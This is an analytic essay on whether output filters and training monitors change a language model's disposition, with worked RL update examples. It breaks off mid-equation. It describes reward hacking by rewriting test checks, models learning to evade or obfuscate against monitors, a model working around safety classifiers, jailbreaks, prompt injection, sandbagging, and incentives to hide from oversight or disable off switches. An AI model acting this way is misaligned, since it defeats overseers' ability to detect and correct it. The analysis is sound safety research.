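# Does External Output Filtering Change What Is Optimized into the Underlying Model?

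## What is an output filter, and by what routes can it affect the model behind it?

An output filter is a separate system that scores what a language model writes and blocks, replaces or reroutes the text when the score passes a threshold. AI developers add these filters to chatbots and coding agents because training a model to refuse harmful requests only partly works. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and the filter is meant to catch those answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a jailbreak success rate of 86% for an unguarded model and 4.4% for a model behind the company's first generation of filters.

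What a user receives from such a system therefore depends on both the filter and the underlying model, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) produce the text. The model's disposition is what it tends to produce without a filter. A refusal on the screen reveals little about that disposition, since a system can behave well either because the model has a good disposition or because the filter catches most of what a bad one produces. Whether the filter also changes the model's disposition depends on the stage of development or use at which it acts.

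### From prompt to verdict

The user sends a prompt, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, scores the exchange so far. If the score stays below a threshold the developer set in advance, the user gets the answer. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer and either shows a refusal or hands the request to another model.

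Anthropic's design of 2026 splits the scoring into two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm:

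$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds so little computation that it can run on every exchange. For a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate small language model.

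When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Escalation is not refusal, so the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. The larger classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because attackers had found ways to make answers look innocent in isolation. In one trick, they got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The final score mixes the two stages:

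$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a raw score, before $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The mixture is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold at zero the answer goes through, although the probe alone would have stopped it. In a month-long trial on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe escalated.

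The developer decides what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages for requests about cybersecurity, but on most interfaces a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would tell users whenever this happened.

Two rates describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a newsletter article, reports a false positive from the day after Fable 5's launch, when the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. When harmful requests are rare, even a tiny false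 positive rate can mean that most flagged exchanges are harmless. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% then flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones.

Recall also depends on which outputs the classifier screens. Recall measured on last year's jailbreaks may be far higher than recall on this year's, and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) look for attacks the classifier misses. In about 1,700 hours, they made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage system and found one high-risk vulnerability.

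A filter is one kind of monitor. A monitor is any classifier, probe or language-model judge that flags unwanted behavior, whether or not it blocks anything. The difference matters in training, where a developer can use a monitor's flags without blocking any text.

### How training changes the weights

The underlying model's weights change only in training. The training method that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's (2025) book of the same name. RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The chapter *Reinforcement learning* in the book's published edition describes the loop that follows. The underlying model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, generates completions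 to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights slightly.

The adjustment makes rewarded outputs likelier. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a common version of it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with rewards that came mostly from automatic checks instead of human preferences. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of its group. Say that 4 of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the four good answers stand 0.75 above it and the other twelve stand 0.25 below. This difference is the advantage, $A$. (Many versions, including the one that Wong and colleagues used, also rescale it by the spread of the group.) The change to the weights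 $\theta$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that this answer becomes likelier. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. One step changes little, but Wong and colleagues ran up to 400 steps of 256 answers each, and over that many steps the small changes add up to a different disposition.

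The algorithm learns only from the answers the model wrote and the number attached to each, with no information about why an answer scored well. This allows reward hacking, which means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing what the developer intended. In the coding tasks that Wong and colleagues built, the reward came from running the model's program against a set of tests. The model could solve the problem, or it could redefine the function that ran the tests so that the check passed regardless of what the program did. The algorithm treats both the same way if they earn the same reward.

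Many current models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final output. Even if a filter scores only the final output, training on that output can change the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

### Four routes back to the model

A filter that acts only at deployment does not change the model's weights. Fitting a probe sets the probe's $W$ and $b$ but leaves the guarded model unchanged, and blocking an answer does not alter the computation that produced it. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable and Claude Mythos with different filters, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. If a developer switches off such a filter, the model still has the disposition it had before. A filter can change the model only by influencing training, which can happen by four routes.

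A filter can affect the model by changing what developers decide to train it for, even if the filter's verdicts never enter a training run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare a separate classifier with two ways of building safety into the main model: training it to classify harmful requests alongside its normal work, or making its own behavior more robust. They list the drawbacks of building safety in: possible side effects on performance, less freedom to patch the model later, and added complexity in an already complex training process. A separate classifier avoids these problems. These are sound engineering reasons to use one, but each is also a reason to leave a weakness in the model unfixed. At the extreme, a developer could release a helpful-only model, one trained to follow requests without any training to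 refuse harmful ones, and leave all refusals to the filter.

Filters can also remove text from the training data. Developers do this before a model exists, and Anthropic's system card lists classification among the methods used to clean and filter the data for Fable 5.1. Developers can also filter during reinforcement learning by dropping the model's own flagged answers from each batch, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Screened answers receive neither reward nor penalty and have no effect on the update. Bad answers that the monitor misses stay in the batch and keep their reward, so the result depends heavily on recall, the share of bad answers the monitor catches. Filters could also remove text from records of deployed use if a developer trained on them. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, but said in June 2026 that it would not train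 new Claude models on this data.

A more direct use of the verdict is to put it into the reward, usually as a penalty subtracted when the monitor flags an output. The penalty can be fixed or grow with the monitor's score. Suppose that the four successful answers in the earlier group of 16 are all reward hacks. The monitor flags three, and a penalty of 1 brings their reward down to 0. It misses the fourth, which keeps its reward of 1. The group's average is now about 0.06, so the unflagged hack is 0.94 above it, while the flagged hacks score the same as the failures. The update therefore favors whatever set the fourth hack apart, perhaps a reassuring comment in the code. An honest solution in the same group would have gained as much. Whether the penalty makes the model behave better or hide its hacks better therefore depends partly on how often it writes honest solutions and how often it writes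 hacks that the monitor misses.

The bad outcome is evasion, a learned change that lowers the monitor's accuracy while the unwanted behavior continues. Evasion is called obfuscation when it also stops the model's reasoning or internal states from showing the behavior. A probe reads activations, which depend on the model's weights, so training can shift the probe's input even if the text stays the same. Training also searches through many answers. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step produces 102,400 answers, about half as many as the attempts that Anthropic's red-teamers made, and the algorithm uses the results of each batch to guide the next.

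The last route is through a filter placed inside the training environment. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, learn partly by trying actions and receiving a reward at the end of the task. If a filter blocks an action during training, the action has no effect, and the agent may get an error message and try something else. Blocking therefore changes what the agent experiences even if the developer never penalizes flagged actions. How the blocked attempt affects the training update depends on how the developer records it. Anthropic's system card reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, deployed inside the company, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases don't establish whether training behind a filter produced the behavior.

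### Reduced pressure and learned evasion

These routes raise two questions. Does relying on a filter weaken the pressure to give the model itself a good disposition? And does training on the filter's verdicts make the model behave better, or only make it better at passing the filter?

Either problem can occur without the other. A developer who never uses the filter's verdicts in training cannot teach the model to evade the filter by penalizing flagged outputs, but may still neglect the model because the filter makes the product look safe. Another developer may work hard on the model's disposition but penalize every flagged output, and end up with a model that has learned to write outputs the monitor misses. To detect reduced pressure, one turns the filter off and counts the underlying model's harmful outputs, ideally comparing them with those of a model whose developer had no filter to rely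 on. To detect evasion, one compares the monitor's recall at the start and end of training, using labels from another source because the monitor's own records count successful evasions as good behavior.

A developer who worries that the filter is hiding the faults of a badly disposed model can feed the filter's verdicts into the reward. This restores the training pressure on the model, but it also rewards any change that lowers the filter's score.

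## Do developers who rely on a filter do less to align the model itself?

Developers have limited staff time and computing power. Once a filter blocks most harmful outputs, making the model itself less likely to write them benefits users less. We can calculate how much less, but it is harder to establish whether developers respond by doing less to align the model, and no study has measured their effort directly.

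### How a filter changes the payoff from training

Suppose that a model writes something harmful in a share $h$ of requests and that the filter has recall $r$. Users then see harmful output in a share

$$v = h(1-r)$$

of requests. Without a filter, training that halves $h$ from 2% to 1% lowers visible harm by one percentage point. With a recall of 95%, the same training lowers visible harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. The gain is one twentieth as large, and the training costs as much as before.

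A recall of 95% is realistic, at least on known kinds of attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's first generation of filters on jailbreaks kept out of the filters' training data. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the filters. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would have answered. At the same recall, halving the model's own failures would have lowered the system's failure rate by only 2.2 percentage points.

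How far a developer would relax depends on what further training costs. Let $D$ be the damage to the developer per unit of visible harm, and suppose that each halving of $h$ costs the same amount. Starting from a rate $h_0$, the developer's total cost is

$$C(h) = D\,h(1-r) + k \ln\frac{h_0}{h}$$

where $k$ sets the price of training. The cost is lowest at

$$h^* = \frac{k}{D(1-r)}$$

provided that $h_0$ is higher than this. A recall of 95% makes $h^*$ twenty times as large as it would be without a filter. Visible harm is then $h^*(1-r) = k/D$, exactly what it would have been with no filter at all, and the developer has taken the whole benefit as saved training. Other cost curves give milder results. If each halving costs twice as much as the one before, the best $h$ rises about 4.5 times and visible harm falls by the same factor. Either way, a developer who cares only about visible harm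 ends up with a worse model behind the filter.

This calculation assumes the number of users stays the same. If the filter makes a wide release possible, each remaining fault does more damage because it affects more people. A developer whose user base grows twentyfold then has as much incentive to align the model as it had without the filter.

### When the model and the filter fail on the same inputs

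The formula assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. Under that assumption, the filter misses a random 5% of the model's harmful outputs, so training that removes harmful outputs leaves recall unchanged. But a disguised request can fool both. Suppose the 2% of outputs that are harmful consists of 1.9% plain cases, which the filter always catches, and 0.1% disguised cases, which it always misses. Average recall is still 95% and users still see 0.10%. Training that removes only plain cases can now halve $h$ without reducing the number of harmful outputs users see. If training removes the disguised cases instead, $h$ falls only from 2% to 1.9%, but users no longer see any harmful outputs.

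So a filter can redirect a developer's incentive to align the model as well as weaken it. Developers have little reason to train on any case if they know only how well the filter performs on average, but those who know which cases it misses still have full reason to train the model on them.

Shared weaknesses also make recall on a test set a poor guide to how much the filter will catch in use. If $h$ is 2% and the filter catches 95% of test attacks but only half of the harmful outputs this particular model produces, harmful outputs reach users at a rate of 1% rather than 0.10%. Halving $h$ would then lower that rate by half a percentage point, ten times the reduction the developer would calculate from the test. Sharma and colleagues describe the model and its classifiers as layers of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others, but a layer can only cover holes that don't line up with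 its own.

Some of Anthropic's figures show how much recall can vary from model to model. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic ran the attacks with and without additional safeguards around the model. The same question applies to these safeguards, though they may not be output filters in the narrow sense. The last column below, calculated from the two rates before it, is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards stopped. All figures are for models that reason before answering.

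| Setting | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 44% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 78% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

In the coding tests, most of the attacks that beat Mythos 5 also beat the safeguards, as one would expect if the model and its safeguards share weaknesses. That evidence is thin because few attacks succeeded, and the computer-use tests point the other way. The browser results are more informative. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally easy to hijack without safeguards, but equivalent safeguards let through thirteen times as many attacks on Mythos 5. A developer who had measured the safeguards' recall on Opus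 4.8 and assumed it would be the same on Mythos 5 would have badly underestimated how many attacks would get through.

Anthropic responded to the browser result by improving the safeguards. The updated version stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in all 129 test scenarios, and Anthropic planned to deploy it across its products. With those safeguards on, the test can no longer measure any benefit from making Mythos 5 itself harder to hijack. That reduces the incentive to work on the model, although Anthropic says it also continues to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

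### What Fable and Mythos show about practice

Measuring effort directly would require records of the staff time and computing power developers spend on safety training before and after they adopt a filter, and nobody has published any. The next best evidence is how the model behaves with its filter off. In its system card, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 to show what the model does without the extra safeguards, and Fable 5, which has the same weights, to show what the public gets.

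On harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Fable's new classifiers target cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and help with building frontier AI systems, so they presumably had little effect on most of these prompts, and the good score comes from the model itself.

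Tests of influence campaigns show more directly that Anthropic still trains its models to refuse. Anthropic asked a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 to run a simulated operation to depress turnout among a candidate's supporters, and the variant met 67.1% of the success criteria. The normally trained model refused essentially from the first turn. When it announced the classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic also said that it trains Claude to refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons.

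A subtler kind of neglect would show up as a small decline in the areas where the filter is strongest, and there is one possible sign of it, though the evidence is weak. Mythos 5, acting as a coding agent without extra safeguards, refused 90.25% of malicious requests, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8 and 95.41% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Fable's classifiers are most aggressive in cybersecurity, so a developer relying on them could have let refusals decline there. But Mythos 5 also helped with 99.64% of legitimate security requests, against 94.84% for Opus 4.8. It may comply more readily in general, and Anthropic may have wanted fewer needless refusals for reasons unrelated to the filter. The test has only 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, so the gap is equivalent to about three prompts. On malicious computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 refused more often than Opus 4.8 (85.71% against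 81.70%) but less often than Mythos Preview (93.75%).

With the safeguards on, the public product behaves quite differently from the underlying model. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 57% of them against Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards and on 5% against Fable 5. In a separate audit, an AI investigator tried to elicit misuse in about 440 sessions per model, and Fable 5 scored as less vulnerable than Opus 4.8. Over half of the Fable transcripts included a switch to Opus 4.8, so some of the good behavior credited to Fable came from Opus 4.8.

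Anthropic has also relied on the filter to handle failures since launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and that Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By then Fable 5 had been out for about three weeks. Changing a classifier is a sensible way to stop a known attack quickly, but it doesn't change the model.

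Without a filter, Anthropic would more likely have withheld Fable than trained a safer model. Understanding AI explains that the company had decided in April not to release Mythos to the general public because of its hacking ability. Training the model to refuse all hacking requests would also have made it useless to the vetted security teams who use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic wants the underlying model to have this ability and uses the filter to control who gets it, so the ability is not a fault that Anthropic left unrepaired.

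Anthropic has kept the arrangement as the models have improved. In the system card for the 5.1 versions, it describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Version 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the split. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the looser safeguards on Mythos are mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

A misuse filter also does little about a model that deceives its user or takes reckless actions on its own initiative. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected the product to be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues for several claims about the models themselves, including that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that testing has missed. It makes separate claims about the mitigations that would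 limit the damage if the models did misbehave. A company that has to publicly defend claims about the models themselves still has a reason to work on them, however much misuse its filters catch.

### Should refusals be in the model at all?

Some people who work on AI safety think developers should rely on the system around the model, rather than its training, to prevent misuse. Training would aim to make the model do what its user intends and to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Classifiers and limits on who gets full access would prevent catastrophic misuse. One attraction is that an obedient model can serve people with very different goals and tastes. This approach also avoids the risk that a model trained to weigh requests against its own values will resist when its developer tries to change them.

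Another argument is that a developer can check who the customer is, while the model has only the conversation. A company's security team can use exploit code to repair its systems, a thief can use the same code to attack them, and the text of their requests may be identical. Fable and Mythos apply this idea to two groups of customers.

The main objection is that filters do not travel with open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer and leave the classifier off, and for those users the model's disposition is the main protection that remains. The arithmetic changes as well. If a share $s$ of use has no filter, harm becomes

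$$v = h\,[(1-s)(1-r) + s]$$

With $s$ at 10% and recall at 95%, halving $h$ from 2% to 1% lowers harm from 0.29% to about 0.15%. That reduction is nearly three times as large as when the filter covered everyone. A developer who takes no responsibility for what others do with the downloaded model will ignore the extra term, even though the harm still occurs.

Defenders of filters reply that refusals don't survive on open weights either, because anyone can fine-tune them away. That is true, and one skilled person can share the stripped model with everyone. Still, removing refusals takes more work than leaving out a classifier, and many people who would like to do harm are neither skilled nor persistent. Both sides largely agree that neither barrier stops a determined attacker. They differ on how much ordinary, non-catastrophic harm matters compared with the benefits of a more obedient model.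 Because fine-tuning can also remove good values, some conclude that the only real answer to catastrophic misuse is to stop dangerous models from spreading.

When only the developer runs a model, the reason to also train the model to refuse is that the filter can fail. During the testing of Anthropic's first classifiers, one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. Skilled attackers also get past filters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single hacking questions to Fable 5. It needed about two more days to extend the method to tasks with several steps, and it still could not reliably get the model to complete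 long ones.

Filters also can't provide some kinds of good behavior, such as a good answer to a user who brings up suicide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some of these conversations worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app gives the model. That change doesn't reach businesses that use the model with their own prompts, but Anthropic said it was also working on a fix in training for future releases.

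### What a model loses when it learns never to refuse

The proposal to leave refusals to a filter assumes that a developer can remove refusals from the model and keep the rest of its character. Researchers on AI safety fellowships, including one run by Anthropic, tested this in 2026 by examining several existing helpful-only models and then training their own.

Some of the existing models had changed in ways unrelated to refusals. Jinx, a helpful-only version of the open model Qwen3-32B, often suggested dangerous or criminal actions in response to ordinary questions and said it wanted world domination. This is called emergent misalignment, when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior spreads to unrelated situations. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed this behavior far less often, usually by wishing for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Several of the models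 also endorsed users' delusions, as if learning never to refuse had taught them never to disagree. The problem with the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instead that it still refused many harmful requests.

Only the developers know how most of these models were made, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The models became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models showed no egregious misalignment, so the effect came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning itself. The tone of the examples may matter too. In a smaller, informal experiment by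 someone else, plainly worded compliance produced much less misalignment than eager or obedient compliance.

These models initially refused harmful requests and were then trained to comply. A developer who relied on a filter from the start could instead never train the model to refuse, so the researchers also tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. After instruction training on only harmless mathematics, some of them still often refused harmful requests, presumably because they had learned to do so from the text they were first trained on. A developer who wants full compliance may therefore have to train for it anyway. Doing so often caused more emergent misalignment in base models than in models that had first learned to be harmless.

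The damage is not inevitable. The researchers wrote a description of a helpful-only character that was otherwise well behaved, and trained models on questions about it alongside the harmful requests. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents based on the description. Emergent misalignment fell, and the models still complied with harmful requests. But they still tended to endorse delusions, and those trained on synthetic documents were more likely to underperform on purpose (sandbag) when a good result would have hindered a goal they had been given. In a reduced version of Anthropic's usual audit, the company's own helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 also had the same very low rate of misaligned actions on its own initiative as the normal model. However, its actions matched its words less well than the normal model's did, and it would help with a misuse request after saying that an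 AI should not.

Most existing helpful-only models still helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts. The character training made refusal instructions more effective. Without it, a developer whose filter failed could not count on a system prompt to restore refusals and would have to retrain the model or take it offline.

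## What does the learning algorithm see when an output is blocked?

When a filter acts during training, its effect on the model depends on how the developer records and rewards the blocked output. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer and the filter replaces it with a refusal. The developer can give the harmful answer the refusal's reward, penalize it, drop it from the batch, or record the refusal as the model's own answer. These choices change the weights differently, even though a user would see the same refusal in every case.

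### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt. It gives a safe, helpful answer with probability 0.5, a harmful answer with probability 0.3 and a refusal with probability 0.2. The reward measures only helpfulness, so the safe and harmful answers both earn 1 and the refusal earns 0. The average reward is 0.8.

Each answer has a logit, a raw score $z$ that the softmax function converts into a probability:

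$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives how training changes the logits after the model writes an answer with advantage $A$ (its reward minus the average). That answer's logit changes by $(1-p)A$ and every other logit by $-pA$, where $p is the probability of the answer whose logit is changing. The learning rate scales all these changes.

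The harmful answer's logit therefore moves by −0.06 when the model writes the safe answer, and by +0.14 when it writes the harmful one. It moves by +0.24 when the model refuses, because a refusal is 0.8 below average and pushing it down lifts everything else. Weighting these by how often the model writes each answer gives

$$0.5(-0.06) + 0.3(0.14) + 0.2(0.24) = +0.06$$

There is a shortcut. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the expected push on any answer's logit is its probability times its advantage:

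$$p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

For the harmful answer, that is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8), which is again +0.06. The table below applies the same update rule to each way of handling the harmful answer, assuming the filter always catches it. The last column gives the harmful answer's probability after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from 30%.

| Treatment of the harmful answer | Push on safe | Push on harmful | Push on refusal | Harmful share after one step |
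|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 | 30.1% |
| Replaced by a refusal earning 0 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 29.4% |
| Penalized to −1 | +0.40 | −0.36 | −0.04 | 28.7% |
| Screened out | +0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | 29.9% |
| Recorded as a refusal | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 29.8% |

Replacement pushes the harmful answer down, even though nobody penalizes it. But the push divided by the answer's probability is −0.5 for both the harmful answer and the refusal, so the algorithm treats writing something harmful and refusing as equally bad.

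That is good enough when a safe answer exists and gets a higher reward, but it fails on prompts that should be refused. Suppose that refusing such a prompt gets a reward of 1, and that the model writes a harmful answer 60% of the time and refuses the other 40%. The filter turns every harmful answer into a refusal, so every output gets a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. However long the model trains on that prompt, it will still write the harmful answer 60% of the time.

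The problem is worse when the filter replaces the blocked output with one that earns a high reward. Fable's filter, for example, passes the request to a weaker model in deployment. If a developer trained with that arrangement, the harmful attempt could receive the reward for the weaker model's answer. With a reward of 0.9 in the three-answer example, the push on the harmful answer would be +0.039, so training would make harmful attempts more common.

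A penalty gives harmful answers a lower reward than refusals. If it takes the harmful answer's reward below about −1.7, the average reward falls below zero, and the algorithm then reinforces refusals as well. A very high penalty may therefore produce a model that refuses more, even where a safe answer was available.

### Why screening is gentler than it looks

Screening removes the harmful answer from the calculation, so the average over the remaining answers is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The updates from safe answers and refusals cancel out on the harmful answer's logit, so that logit does not change. The harmful answer's probability falls only because the safe answer's logit rises.

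This result depends on also leaving the dropped answers' rewards out of the average, as Wong and colleagues did in their screening. If the developer dropped the harmful answers but kept their rewards in the average, the baseline would stay at 0.8 and the harmful logit would get a small upward push of about 0.02.

The difference between screening and replacement grows over many steps. By the time screening has cut refusals to 1% of answers, the harmful answer still makes up 9%, compared with about 1.1% under replacement at the same point. After that, nearly all the answers that pass screening earn the same reward, so the training signal is weak and the harmful answer declines very slowly.

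In tasks with several steps, dropping episodes can even make things worse. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where an agent chooses between two routes. Ignoring time discounting, one is worth 1/2 on average and the other 1/3, and the poorer route sometimes leads to a state where a human interrupts. If the developer deletes every interrupted episode, only the uninterrupted trips along the poorer route remain, and these are worth 2/3, so the agent now prefers the route on which people interrupt it.

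A coding agent could pick up the same bias. Suppose opening the test files sometimes leads to a hack, which the monitor flags, and sometimes helps the agent finish honestly. Screening deletes the hacks, so opening the test files looks better than it is, and the agent does it more often.

### Recording what the filter did

The last row of the table comes from a different field, the safe control of robots, vehicles and similar systems. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed methods in which a safety function overrides dangerous actions. The methods differ in the feedback the learner gets after an override. Some assign the reward that followed to the agent's original action, some add a penalty, and some record the safe action as if the agent had chosen it.

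In the three-answer example, recording the safe action attributes every blocked output to refusals. The refusal logit drops by 0.25, its largest drop in any row, while the harmful answer's logit doesn't change. Krasowski and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Many algorithms are on-policy, meaning they assume their data came from the current policy, and a substituted action didn't. They suggest that this kind of record suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions another policy chose.

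In the paper's own tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty improved performance. The safety function ran throughout, so the results are evidence of how well the whole system works, but provide little evidence of what the agent would do without the safety function.

### A disguised answer earns what a safe one does

So far the filter has caught every harmful answer. Suppose the harmful 30% instead consists of 29% plain answers, which the filter catches, and 1% disguised ones, which it always misses. A disguised answer reaches the user, earns a reward of 1, and has the same advantage as the safe answer. That advantage is 0.20 with no filter, 0.49 when the filter replaces plain harmful answers, and 0.78 when the developer gives them a reward of −1. Stricter treatment of the answers the filter catches therefore raises the advantage of every answer that gets through, including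 disguised harmful ones.

The disguised answer doesn't necessarily take over, because the push on each answer's logit is its probability times its advantage. With replacement, the safe answer's logit gets a push of +0.245 and the disguised answer's only +0.005, so the disguised answer's share falls slightly. But suppose a model solves a hard coding problem honestly 2% of the time, while 5% of its attempts are hacks that the monitor misses. The disguised hack then gets two and a half times the push of the honest solution.

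### The policy as learned and the policy as executed

The example covers a single choice, but an agent takes many actions in sequence, and an early action can affect whether the filter intervenes later. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows what different algorithms learn in this case.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for how each action leads from one state to the next, rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. To this they add an action-selection function

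$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the agent actually carries out action $a$ in state $s$ if its policy is $\pi$. They call the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. Without overrides, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is just $\pi(a \mid s)$.

The model thus has two policies. The virtual policy is the one the algorithm learns, and it corresponds to the model's disposition. The empirical policy is the one that results after any override. In the three-answer example with replacement, the virtual policy is 0.5 safe, 0.3 harmful and 0.2 refusal, while the empirical policy is 0.5 safe, 0 harmful and 0.5 refusal.

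$P_A$ can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action it picked. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who tries to interpret a network's hidden activations and lets the agent continue only if satisfied. A probe that can block outputs automates this check.

An agent could avoid overrides in two ways. It could change its current behavior, either by choosing actions that don't trigger an override or by making its network look harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to do this an adversarial policy incentive. It could also steer toward situations where overrides are rarer, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. They call the pressure to do this an adversarial state incentive.

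### Which algorithms learn to avoid the override?

How a learning algorithm treats a blocked output depends on the equation it is designed to satisfy. Langlois and Everitt compare several equations that lead to the same best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process but have different solutions once something overrides the agent's actions.

Reward maximization searches for the policy that collects the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and keeping what scores well. Since the reward comes after any override, the best policy is adapted to the override, and both incentives are present.

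Q-learning works differently. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from carrying out action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterward. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$P_A$ doesn't appear in it. The reward goes to the action the agent carried out, and the maximum covers every action, including those an override would stop. So the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, and neither incentive arises.

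Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a specific next action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\, Q(s',a')$$

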